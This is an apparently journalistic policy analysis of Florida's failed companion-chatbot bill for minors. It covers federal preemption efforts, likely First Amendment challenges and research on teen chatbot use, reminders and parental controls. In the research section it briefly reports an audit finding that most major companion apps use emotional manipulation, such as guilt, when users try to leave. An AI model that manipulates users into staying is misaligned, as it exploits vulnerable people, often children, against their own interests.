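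The Minnesota case is the best evidence that Florida could have attracted federal opposition. The department opposed Minnesota's law even though it targets sexual images made without consent, and few kinds of regulation are easier to support. But Minnesota's law is harsher than the Florida rules on children's accounts. According to xAI, a platform can be liable under Minnesota's law without knowing what its users did, whereas Florida would have penalized only knowing or reckless violations of those rules, at up to $50,000 each.

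In both Colorado and Minnesota, a company sued and the federal government then took its side. Florida would probably have faced an industry lawsuit whatever Trump did, since the trade group CCIA was already fighting the state's social media law in court. Federal support would have helped the companies, but they would still have had to convince a judge.

### The Commerce Department's list and the money behind it

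Trump also gave the Commerce Department until March 11 to publish a review of existing state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. At a minimum, the review had to identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) pointed out that the list would not itself invalidate any law. That would require a lawsuit and a court order, which could take months or years.

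A place on the list could still have cost Florida money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion federal effort to extend high-speed internet. The department was supposed to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for the program's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. Bullock cited an estimate that these funds would total more than $21 billion nationwide.

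Beyond broadband funding, the order told every federal agency to consider whether it could attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that had passed an unwelcome AI law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. If Florida had enacted the bill, it might therefore have had to choose between enforcing it and keeping a grant.

Bullock thought the part of the order dealing with funding was the most likely to influence states. He expected it to work best on Republican politicians, who have more reason than Democrats to avoid a fight with the administration. A Florida House member could reasonably have worried about this.

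In April, however, nobody could have told that member which laws would count or how much money was at stake. Axios reported on April 24 that the Commerce Department had not completed the list or the broadband notice. The department still had not published either one in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market advocacy group.

A list published on time could not have included Florida's bill, because the review covered only existing laws. The delay meant a later list could include any law Florida enacted in the spring, but other states' laws were more obvious candidates. The order criticized Colorado's law by name. In February, two Republican members of Congress wrote to the commerce secretary about that law and New York's RAISE Act, which concerns the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy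 send letter* (2026). Neither law is mainly about children and chatbots.

### What the two commissions could do

The order's instruction to the Federal Communications Commission depended on the same missing list. Within 90 days of the list's publication, the commission had to start considering whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The 90-day period had not begun by April and could not have begun by the time the Washington Legal Foundation wrote in June.

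A federal disclosure standard might have affected the bill's hourly "not human" notices. But the order refers to a standard for AI "models", which seems to describe reports from the companies that build them more than notices in a bank's chat window. The commission would also have had to finish its proceeding before any state rule was at risk.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Trump gave it the narrower task of explaining when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. Its statement was also due on March 11, but on April 24 a spokesman told Axios that it would come out "very soon".

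In July, the FTC (2026) released a proposal arguing that an AI company may be deceiving its customers if it distorts its system's answers to serve an ideological aim without telling them. On this theory, a state law that forces a company to do so conflicts with federal law, and the commission gave Colorado's act as an example. Commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment until July 31. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) noted that Colorado had since revised the act.

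EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, objected that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. That may be slightly too broad, since agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations. But a policy statement is not a regulation. It sets out how an agency reads a statute, and a court can disagree.

Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, Florida's bill would have been a poor target. The required notice that a bot is not human would have been accurate. The duty to keep sexual material away from minors would have restricted what a chatbot could produce for them without requiring any false statements.

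### The exception for child safety

The executive order does contain an exception for child safety, though it is easy to read too much into it. Trump told two advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to draft a recommendation to Congress for a national AI law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft could not propose preempting "otherwise lawful State AI laws" on:

- child safety
- AI computing and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms
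- a state government's own purchase and use of AI
- other topics that officials might add later

These limits apply only to the recommendation. As Bullock pointed out, they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Some conservative commentators expected officials to leave such laws alone anyway. Bullock was less sure, because "child safety" is a loose category and states could rewrite laws the White House dislikes so that they fit it.

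In December 2025 Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, gave a narrower assurance that generally applicable state laws protecting children would survive preemption. Such laws cover conduct regardless of the technology, as a ban on child sexual abuse material does, so they don't include a consent rule written specifically for companion chatbots. But the order's exception refers to state *AI* laws, so it must cover at least some rules written for AI. Florida's rules on children's accounts fit that exception well, though they fit Sacks's description rather badly.

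The White House released its recommendation, a legislative framework, on March 20. The framework contains more than two dozen proposals but does not explain how to turn them into legislation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). It is not binding, as the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) noted. In it, the White House asks Congress for age-verification requirements and privacy protections for AI services that children are likely to use, along with tools for parents. It also says that AI platforms open to minors should reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm, according to NTD's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

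Much of this resembles what the Florida Senate had passed 16 days earlier. DeSantis could fairly cite the president's support for similar child protections, though Perez could reply that the president wanted Congress to write them. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, suggested that the White House may have put child safety first because the issue had become important to both parties, or because doing so would make preemption easier to accept.

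The table applies the order's exceptions to each part of Florida's bill.

| Part of the bill | Does it look like child-safety law? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent, controls and alerts for companion chatbot accounts | Yes | These rules apply only to minors, and the White House also wants tools for parents |
| Break reminders and measures against sexual material | Yes | These also apply only to minors' accounts |
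| Rules for AI teaching tools | Probably | They protect students; in public schools, the exception for a state's own use of AI may also apply |
| Ban on AI contracts with certain foreign-linked companies | No | The separate exception for state purchasing covers most of it |
| Hourly "not human" notices for bots | No | Adults would have received them too, even from a bank's customer-service chatbot |
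| Limits on selling or disclosing personal data | No | They protect users of every age |
| Consent to commercial AI-made likenesses | No | It protects anyone's image |

If Congress had preempted everything outside the exceptions, Florida would have lost the last three rules. Losing the likeness rule would have mattered little because it added little to existing state law. Children with companion chatbot accounts would still have received their own hourly reminders. The main losses would have been the notices for adults and the data rule.

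The House could have addressed this in advance by cutting those three rules. Almost all of the remaining bill would have fit within the categories that Trump had told his advisers not to preempt. The bill could still have faced a lawsuit, but it would have been hard to describe as defying the president's order.

### Preemption in Congress

Only Congress could have settled whether states could regulate AI, and it had already rejected the broadest proposal to stop them. In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's main budget bill. Senators turned it into a "temporary pause" linked to broadband money, and the final revision tried to exempt state laws on "child online safety". That exemption might have protected Florida's rules on children's accounts, but not its notices for adults. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

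Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were promoting preemption again by November. When Bullock wrote in December, Congress had passed none of the preemption proposals the White House backed, and he thought the forthcoming framework would most likely fail too.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft called the "Trump America AI Act" on March 18, 2026, two days before the White House published its framework. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally reflected the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and AI developers' liability. The draft also proposed repealing Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

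The most developed U.S. House proposal appeared on June 4, five weeks after Florida's special session. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks from their models. Their draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also have written some existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

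This draft probably would not have blocked most of Florida's bill. Asking for a parent's consent or showing a notice affects how a company offers a chatbot, not how it develops the underlying model. The duty to stop a chatbot from producing sexual material for minors is less clear, because a company might retrain its model to comply but could also use a filter. The draft's main safety duties dealt with catastrophic risk, so they would not have replaced Florida's parental controls.

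Some Democrats and AI-safety advocates disliked even this more limited preemption. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that by mid-September no AI bill seemed to have enough support to pass. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on another bill but had not released it. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

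Some House Democrats wanted to delay the September recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties urged Congress on September 24 to establish comprehensive rules for AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI rules by early December.

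Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January, following the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to persist but sees a chance of a federal standard. Bills that the current Congress has not passed will expire when its term ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Was Perez right to expect federal action?

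Perez had some grounds in April for saying Congress would act "soon". The White House had said a month earlier that it hoped to advance legislation "in the next few months", according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the week before the special session, House Republicans in Washington released data privacy bills and said they would turn to AI next, Axios reported. But Congress had failed more than once in 2025 to agree on preemption, and the White House had sent it four pages of priorities instead of a bill.

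The prediction has not held up well so far. Trump became a less likely source of federal rules. In posts in September, he dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He was responding to a debate about the most advanced models, so the posts do not show that he had abandoned his proposals on children. But they make it harder to argue that Florida should have waited for him.

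DeSantis was right that Congress would not act in 2026, but he was too quick to blame only the technology companies. Their lobbying may well have contributed, but Roll Call also reported that some Democrats objected to weak federal standards, some Republicans doubted the need for regulation, and the president opposed it. Some of the warnings that prompted September's debate came from the AI industry itself.

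Leek's more modest prediction of a long wait has been the most accurate. If the House had passed the bill in April and DeSantis had signed it, the rules on children's accounts would have taken effect on July 1. Five months later, there was still no federal AI law to displace them, although a court might have blocked them on other grounds.

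## Whether the chatbot rules would survive in court

A company that wanted to block the bill would probably have sued under the First Amendment, which forbids governments to make laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The duty to keep sexual material away from minors had the best chance of surviving, and the basic notice that a bot is not human also had a good chance. The parental consent rule was the most likely to be struck down, although a federal appeals court made it easier to defend in October 2026, six months after the House let the bill die.

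### Is a chatbot's output speech?

States can regulate most products if they have a rational reason. If a chatbot's words were not speech, Florida could have regulated companion chatbots under much the same standard, and the consent rule would probably have survived a court challenge.

The best-known ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia filed after her son's death. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what its characters wrote, much as they have a right to play video games. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and said she was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that stage. She drew partly on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether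 a company is expressing anything when it leaves decisions about content to AI.

Conway left the question open, and the case settled before she had to answer it. No court appears to have answered it since in a ruling on a state companion chatbot law.

Florida could not safely have counted on winning this argument. Although nobody at the company chooses each sentence a chatbot writes, people design the characters, and users read the replies for ideas and information, as they might read a book. Users also write their own side of the conversation.

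Florida had already made a related argument in defense of its 2024 social media law, saying that the law only stopped platforms from making contracts with children. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025), all three judges on a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, thought the First Amendment applied, though they disagreed about much else. The majority reasoned that the law determined who could speak and read on certain platforms. The AI bill also described its consent rule as a limit on contracts, and even declared that a platform made a contract by letting a minor account holder use it. That wording probably would not have stopped a court from applying the First Amendment.

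### Content-based and content-neutral rules

When a law restricts speech, judges ask whether it is content-based, meaning that it singles out a topic or message. They presume that a content-based law is unconstitutional unless the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test, which is called strict scrutiny.

Courts apply only intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law, meaning one whose justification is unrelated to the message. The law must advance an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. For example, a two-hour daily limit on all of teenagers' conversations with chatbots would be content-neutral, while a ban on chatbots discussing dating with teenagers would be content-based.

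Two Supreme Court cases show how much depends on the level of scrutiny a court applies. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down, 7–2, a California law that barred shops from selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the First Amendment protects games as it protects books and films, and that a state cannot create a new exception for violence just because the audience is young. He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out violent content. The law failed that test because California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and small effects on children, and the state had not restricted other violent entertainment.

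California also argued that it was helping parents, who could still buy the games for their children. Scalia replied that laws requiring a parent's consent to speech impose "governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto". That reasoning weighs strongly against Florida's consent rule.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) helps the state much more. Texas required commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep such material from children, and that adults' right to see it does not include a right to avoid proving their age. He concluded that the law burdened adults only incidentally and therefore had to satisfy only intermediate scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened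 adults' access to speech based on its content.

*Paxton* concerned material that children have no right to obtain. Most of what a chatbot tells a 16-year-old, whether about algebra or a breakup, isn't that kind of material. Florida could cite the case to argue that age checks are a modest burden, but the ruling doesn't establish that the state may require a parent's permission for ordinary conversation.

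### The fight over Florida's social media law

The bill's account rules were largely copied from a social media law, so the court challenge to that law is their closest test. Two trade groups, CCIA and NetChoice, sued in October 2024 to block the law's age limits and consent rule.

In June 2025, Judge Mark Walker issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the state from enforcing the account restrictions. He considered the law content-neutral but thought it burdened far too much speech. He compared it to a North Carolina law that kept sex offenders off social media, which the Supreme Court had struck down in 2017. He thought parents already had tools to supervise their children, and that the state could run a campaign to teach parents how to use them.

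On November 25, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit voted 2–1 to stay the injunction, which let Florida enforce the law during the appeal. Judge Elizabeth Branch, writing for the majority, agreed with Walker that the law was content-neutral but thought it was narrow enough. It applied only to platforms with features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, and only if many young users spent hours on them, and it did not restrict 16- and 17-year-olds. Florida had also concluded that existing parental controls were not working, and Branch did not think a judge should override that policy choice.

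Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented. She thought the law was content-based because it covered sites where users talk to each other but not streaming services with similar features, such as Disney+. She would have ruled against it even under intermediate scrutiny, partly because checking children's ages would force adults to identify themselves too.

The appeals court heard arguments on March 10, 2026, according to the Florida Senate's staff analysis of the AI bill. A lawmaker reading that analysis in April would have known that Florida could enforce its social media law for the time being, but not whether the law would survive the appeal.

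Florida won on October 14, when a three-judge panel unanimously threw out Walker's injunction, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that the law applied whatever people discussed on a platform: "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected". The court said the law affects speech but "likely does so in a content-neutral manner", according to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026).

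The word "likely" matters because the judges were reviewing a preliminary injunction and had not reached a final verdict. NetChoice said it was considering its options. The trade groups had also called the law too vague but did not rely on that claim when they asked for the injunction. On the same day, the appeals court sent Florida's separate enforcement case against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, back to state court, so state judges may also rule on the law.

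### Why the consent rule was more exposed

The AI bill left out several limits in the social media law that had helped persuade Branch.

| Point of comparison | Social media law | AI bill | Effect on Florida's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | No accounts under 14; consent at 14 and 15 | Consent for everyone under 18 | Milder for younger children, but harder to defend for older teenagers |
| Services covered | Platforms with listed features where at least 10% of daily users under 16 average two hours a day | Any companion chatbot platform, however little children use it | Weaker |
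| Use without an account | Still possible | Consent also needed if the platform recognizes an unregistered child by a unique identifier | Weaker |
| Exemptions that depend on topic | None | Video game and theme park chatbots, if they avoid certain subjects | Much weaker |
| Parents' access to messages | Not required | Copies of every conversation with the chatbot | A new burden for judges to weigh |

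The exemption for games and theme parks could have caused serious legal trouble. A game's chatbot would have lost it by discussing subjects such as mental health, so whether a child needed a parent's consent could have depended on the topic of conversation. That is close to the standard definition of a content-based rule. A judge might have struck down the exemption and kept the rest, as the Supreme Court did with a robocall law in 2020. But the consent rule could then have applied to game characters that senators had meant to exempt.

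The definition of a companion chatbot had a similar problem, because it depended partly on "emotion-based questions". If one chatbot remembers a boy's favorite football team and keeps asking him about the score, while another asks how the team's loss made him feel, only the second clearly meets that part of the definition. Florida could reasonably have argued that it was regulating a design feature that makes chatbots habit-forming, as autoplay does for video. But autoplay works the same way whatever the video is about, while this part of the definition depends on what the chatbot asks.

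If a judge had accepted Florida's answer, the state would have had a decent chance under the October ruling, at least for younger children. Otherwise, it would have had to satisfy strict scrutiny and address Scalia's remark about a parental veto. The closest comparison on age is a Mississippi law that requires a parent's consent for any minor's social media account. In 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh said the law was probably unconstitutional but agreed to let Mississippi enforce it while the case continued.

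Parents' access to transcripts raises a separate issue, because a 17-year-old who knows her father can read every message may not ask about religion or her sexuality. The state would be requiring a company to give the messages to parents, though it would not be reading them itself. The social media case offers little guidance because the law in that case has no such rule.

### What adults would have had to prove

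The Department of Legal Affairs could have written rules that made age checks hard to avoid, as it did for the social media law. Under the social media rules, a platform that uses a reasonable age check on everyone who accesses the service can protect itself from a charge that it willfully disregarded a child's age.

Branch acknowledged that age checks burden adults but, citing *Paxton*, found that acceptable. Rosenbaum feared that people would say less about politics, religion and family if a platform knew who they were. Her concern is stronger for chatbots, because people tell them things they would never post on Instagram. But under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, age checks alone would probably not have made the bill unconstitutional, particularly if the department had allowed methods that don't retain anyone's identity.

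### Notices and reminders

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make private companies deliver its messages. Martinez listed this problem, known as compelled speech, among the unresolved issues SB 482 raised. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, established an exception. A state may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

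A notice that a companion chatbot is not human fits this exception well because it is short and true, and it corrects a mistake that some users might make. The bill's hourly notices are harder to justify for a bank's customer-service bot, which hardly anyone would mistake for a person. In 2018, the Supreme Court sided with unlicensed pregnancy centers that objected to a California notice, partly because the state had shown only a hypothetical need for it. A bank could have made the same argument, and a judge might have blocked the notices for obvious bots while upholding them for companions.

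The message telling minors to take a break was a little more vulnerable because it was advice, not a fact about the product. Before *Paxton* reached the Supreme Court, another federal appeals court upheld the Texas law's age checks but blocked the health warnings it required on pornography sites, finding their claims too controversial. Florida's reminder was much milder, and a judge might have treated it as harmless. The state could also have made it easier to defend by requiring platforms to display how long the child had been chatting.

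### Sexual material

The duty to take reasonable measures against "material harmful to minors" was content-based, but it was the chatbot rule most likely to survive in court, because the Supreme Court has allowed states to keep children from getting sexual material that is obscene for minors since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). *Paxton* reaffirmed that power. Florida's duty applied only to minors' accounts, so it would not have limited what adults could read.

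The accompanying duty to stop chatbots from encouraging the conduct such material depicts was more likely to be struck down. Some relationship advice to a 17-year-old might count as encouragement without being obscene itself, and the First Amendment may protect it. A judge could have avoided the problem by reading the duty narrowly.

### Why lawyers disagree

Walker, Branch and Rosenbaum reached three different conclusions about the same social media law. Calvert (2026), in *Restricting Minors’ Access to Social Media*, wrote that the split revealed "First Amendment rifts".

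One of those disagreements is about parents. Scalia saw a consent requirement as government control over what children read and hear. Thomas dissented in *Brown*, 14 years before he wrote *Paxton*, arguing that the First Amendment as originally understood gave nobody a right to speak to children without going through their parents. A judge who shares Thomas's view would have little trouble upholding Florida's rule. Chatbots add another disagreement, because lawyers who see them as products with habit-forming features will start from different cases than those who see them as closer to an interactive book.

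How a company sues can also decide the result. On October 15, the day after Florida's victory, the Eleventh Circuit ruled for Georgia in a challenge to its law requiring a parent's consent for social media accounts under 16. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the judges as finding that NetChoice had attacked the whole law without adequately addressing the "full range" of situations it covered. The group had not listed all of its own members that the law affected. The judges therefore did not decide whether Georgia's consent rule is constitutional.

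A trade group challenging Florida's entire consent rule would have faced the same difficulty, because it would have had to account for romantic companions, general assistants with a memory, and social networks that host chatbot characters. A single company could have avoided most of that work by challenging the rule only as it applied to its own service. The maker of a chatbot that discusses novels with 17-year-olds, for example, might have had a better chance of winning than a trade group suing on behalf of the whole industry.

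## Whether the rules would protect children

The research gives some support to the bill's parental time limits but little to its hourly reminders. Researchers have run most chatbot experiments on adults, though, and several of the most useful studies came out after the House let the bill die.

### How many teenagers confide in chatbots

In the fall of 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents. It found that 16% of the teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

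An earlier survey by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, found that a far higher share of teenagers, 72%, had used AI companions and that 13% used them daily, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from the California School Boards Association. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions of a companion. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) explains that the higher figure counts general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions when teenagers use them to talk about their day or share feelings.

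Young people also seem to be confiding in chatbots more. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. The share was 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21, which implies about 16% among minors. Of those who had asked, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though that doesn't mean the advice was good.

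### Harm and benefit

Heavy users of companion chatbots tend to be worse off, but it is hard to tell why. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and users who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The associations were small, and they don't show which came first, since someone whose friends have drifted away may turn to a chatbot for company.

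Experiments deal with this problem by assigning people at random, and so far they have found neither much harm nor much benefit on average:

- Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Some got a version that the researchers had tuned to seek a relationship. It made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 percentage points, and the month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.
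- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games turned out to be more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).
- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, varied the topic and the use of voice or text among 981 people for four weeks. Neither made a significant difference to loneliness or dependence.
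- In a trial with 296 first-semester university students, two weeks with a supportive chatbot eased loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Texting a randomly chosen fellow student did help, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

The clearest sign of harm comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants, some for one day and others for two weeks. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary), and saw more people in person. Their general emotional state did not improve. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result is weak evidence about AI companions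 in particular.

None of these experiments focused on children, and an average across a few hundred people can't reveal a rare disaster like the one Megan Garcia alleged in her lawsuit. The research review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that studies have documented dependence and the loss of human company in some groups, but have not measured either effect across the whole population.

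### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

The bill's notices are based on the assumption that people will grow less attached to a chatbot if they are repeatedly reminded that it is software. Two researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, disputed this in an opinion paper in February 2026, two weeks before the Senate first passed the bill. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their argument that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to software, and that many confide in it because it won't judge them or tell the whole school.

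They also think reminders can cause harm. A teenager who feels that only the chatbot supports her may feel lonelier when reminded that it isn't a person, and in the worst cases, they warn, a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts. They did not test this hypothesis in an experiment, but it is plausible. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, describes a user who was upset to know that the chatbot was artificial.

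Laestadius wants research on when a service should send reminders and when it should pause them. Florida's bill would not have allowed a pause, so the notice would have appeared after an hour even if the child was writing about suicide.

The closest test on children gives the idea behind the notices more support. Kim and colleagues asked 284 children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two short conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. One chatbot was warm and promised always to be there. The other stated that AI has no feelings and kept to a neutral, informational tone. The children rated both on a scale of one to five:

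| Average rating by the children | Warm chatbot | Openly non-human chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Seems human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues describe the two chatbots as similarly helpful, although the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust. They also found that children who preferred the warm chatbot had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. So the children most likely to become attached may also be the least likely to want a reminder.

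The experiment changed the chatbot's whole manner, and the children only read the conversations. Adding a notice to an affectionate chatbot is a much smaller change and may well have a smaller effect.

Kirk's trial also suggests that the way a chatbot talks matters, but the bill did not regulate that. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, when people tried to say goodbye. Under the bill, a child could have seen a notice to take a break and then a chatbot message pleading with her to stay. Uthmeier's request for an injunction against OpenAI would address this more directly, because he wants to change how ChatGPT talks.

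### Reminders to take a break

TikTok tried a similar measure, a default prompt that appeared after 60 minutes of use in a day, and found in its own tests that it had little impact, according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). Daily use fell by a minute and a half, according to *Sealed TikTok court documents show time limit tool effectively did nothing*.

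Users had to enter a passcode to continue past TikTok's prompt. The bill required only a clear notice, which a child could have dismissed. People may respond differently to a chatbot than to a stream of videos, but Florida had no obvious reason to expect a weaker prompt to work better.

### Consent and parental controls

The best argument for the consent rule is that it would at least alert parents to their children's chatbot accounts, which many don't know about. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents thought their teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that more than four in ten had never had a parent talk to them about AI safety.

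The consent requirement would also have reached families who never look for parental controls. The Family Online Safety Institute surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children in the United States and Australia (FOSI, 2026). Among families with smartphones, 49% had parental controls on them and 68% had at least one household rule. The institute's head told Fortune (2025) that some parents who use controls have their children help set them up. The bill required consent but let parents decide whether to use the controls, so perhaps half of them would not have used them.

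Evidence on whether controls work is mixed. In FOSI's survey, between 81% and 86% of the parents and children who used a control said it worked, depending on the control. Disney and TikTok funded that research, and a family can be satisfied with a control that doesn't make the child safer. Meta's Project MYST, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, found no association between parental supervision and teenagers' ability to manage their social media use, according to The American Bazaar. This finding does not prove that supervision is useless, because parents may supervise most closely when a child is already struggling.

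Time limits have the best support of any of the bill's duties, though that support is thin. Zhao's experiment shows that cutting people off from AI can make them less lonely, and a limit set by a parent, unlike a reminder, stops the conversation. But the effect on loneliness was small, the participants mostly used AI to get things done, and two weeks without AI is a much bigger change than an hour less each evening.

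### Getting past the age check

A child who claims to be an adult escapes nearly all of this. Asking for a birth date stops only children who answer honestly. Checking an identity document is stricter, but a teenager may be able to borrow one. A system that guesses age from a face or from someone's writing will confuse some 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, so the company has to decide whether it would rather treat some adults as children or some children as adults. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI promised that its planned age-prediction system would apply its teenage settings whenever it was unsure.

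The consent rule would also have given some children a new reason to lie about their age. A 15-year-old who expected her father to refuse could have signed up as a 21-year-old. If the platform accepted that age, her father would have received no alerts and she would have lost the protections against sexual material. She would have been safer with an account under her real age that needed no consent but automatically included those protections. It is impossible to estimate how many children would have done this without knowing which age checks the platforms would have used.

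### When a parent can read everything

The bill would have entitled a consenting parent to copies of every conversation their child had with a chatbot. Many young people would probably hate this. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

Supporters and critics of the bill can both use these numbers. Parents can't help a child they don't know is in trouble, and transcripts would let them find out. But a teenager who confides in a chatbot because it is private may stop once it isn't, or may move to an app that doesn't require her age. She might be better off without the chatbot if it was giving her bad advice, but she would lose useful support if it was encouraging her to see a doctor.

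McBain and colleagues did not ask why people kept quiet or what they would do if a parent could read their conversations. None of the other studies tested this either, so there is no direct evidence from them for or against the transcript rule. A narrower rule would have carried less risk, such as one that gave parents alerts and summaries of use but kept ordinary conversations private, at least for older teenagers.

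### Alerts about self-harm

OpenAI has offered alerts to parents since September 2025. When its software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case. If they see acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI says that it will sometimes raise a false alarm and that it prefers this to staying silent. Its announcement gives no figures for false alarms or missed cases.

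Those figures matter a great deal because serious cases are rare. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users talk about suicide in a given week, according to company data in *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day*. If the same share applied to 100,000 teenagers, 150 of them would do so. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the software catches 90% of those teenagers and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

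- correct flags: 90% of 150 = 135
- missed: 15
- false flags: 1% of 99,850 = about 1,000

Roughly seven of every eight flags would be false, even though the software sounds accurate. Human reviewers could remove many of the false flags, but this would mean having strangers read a child's messages.

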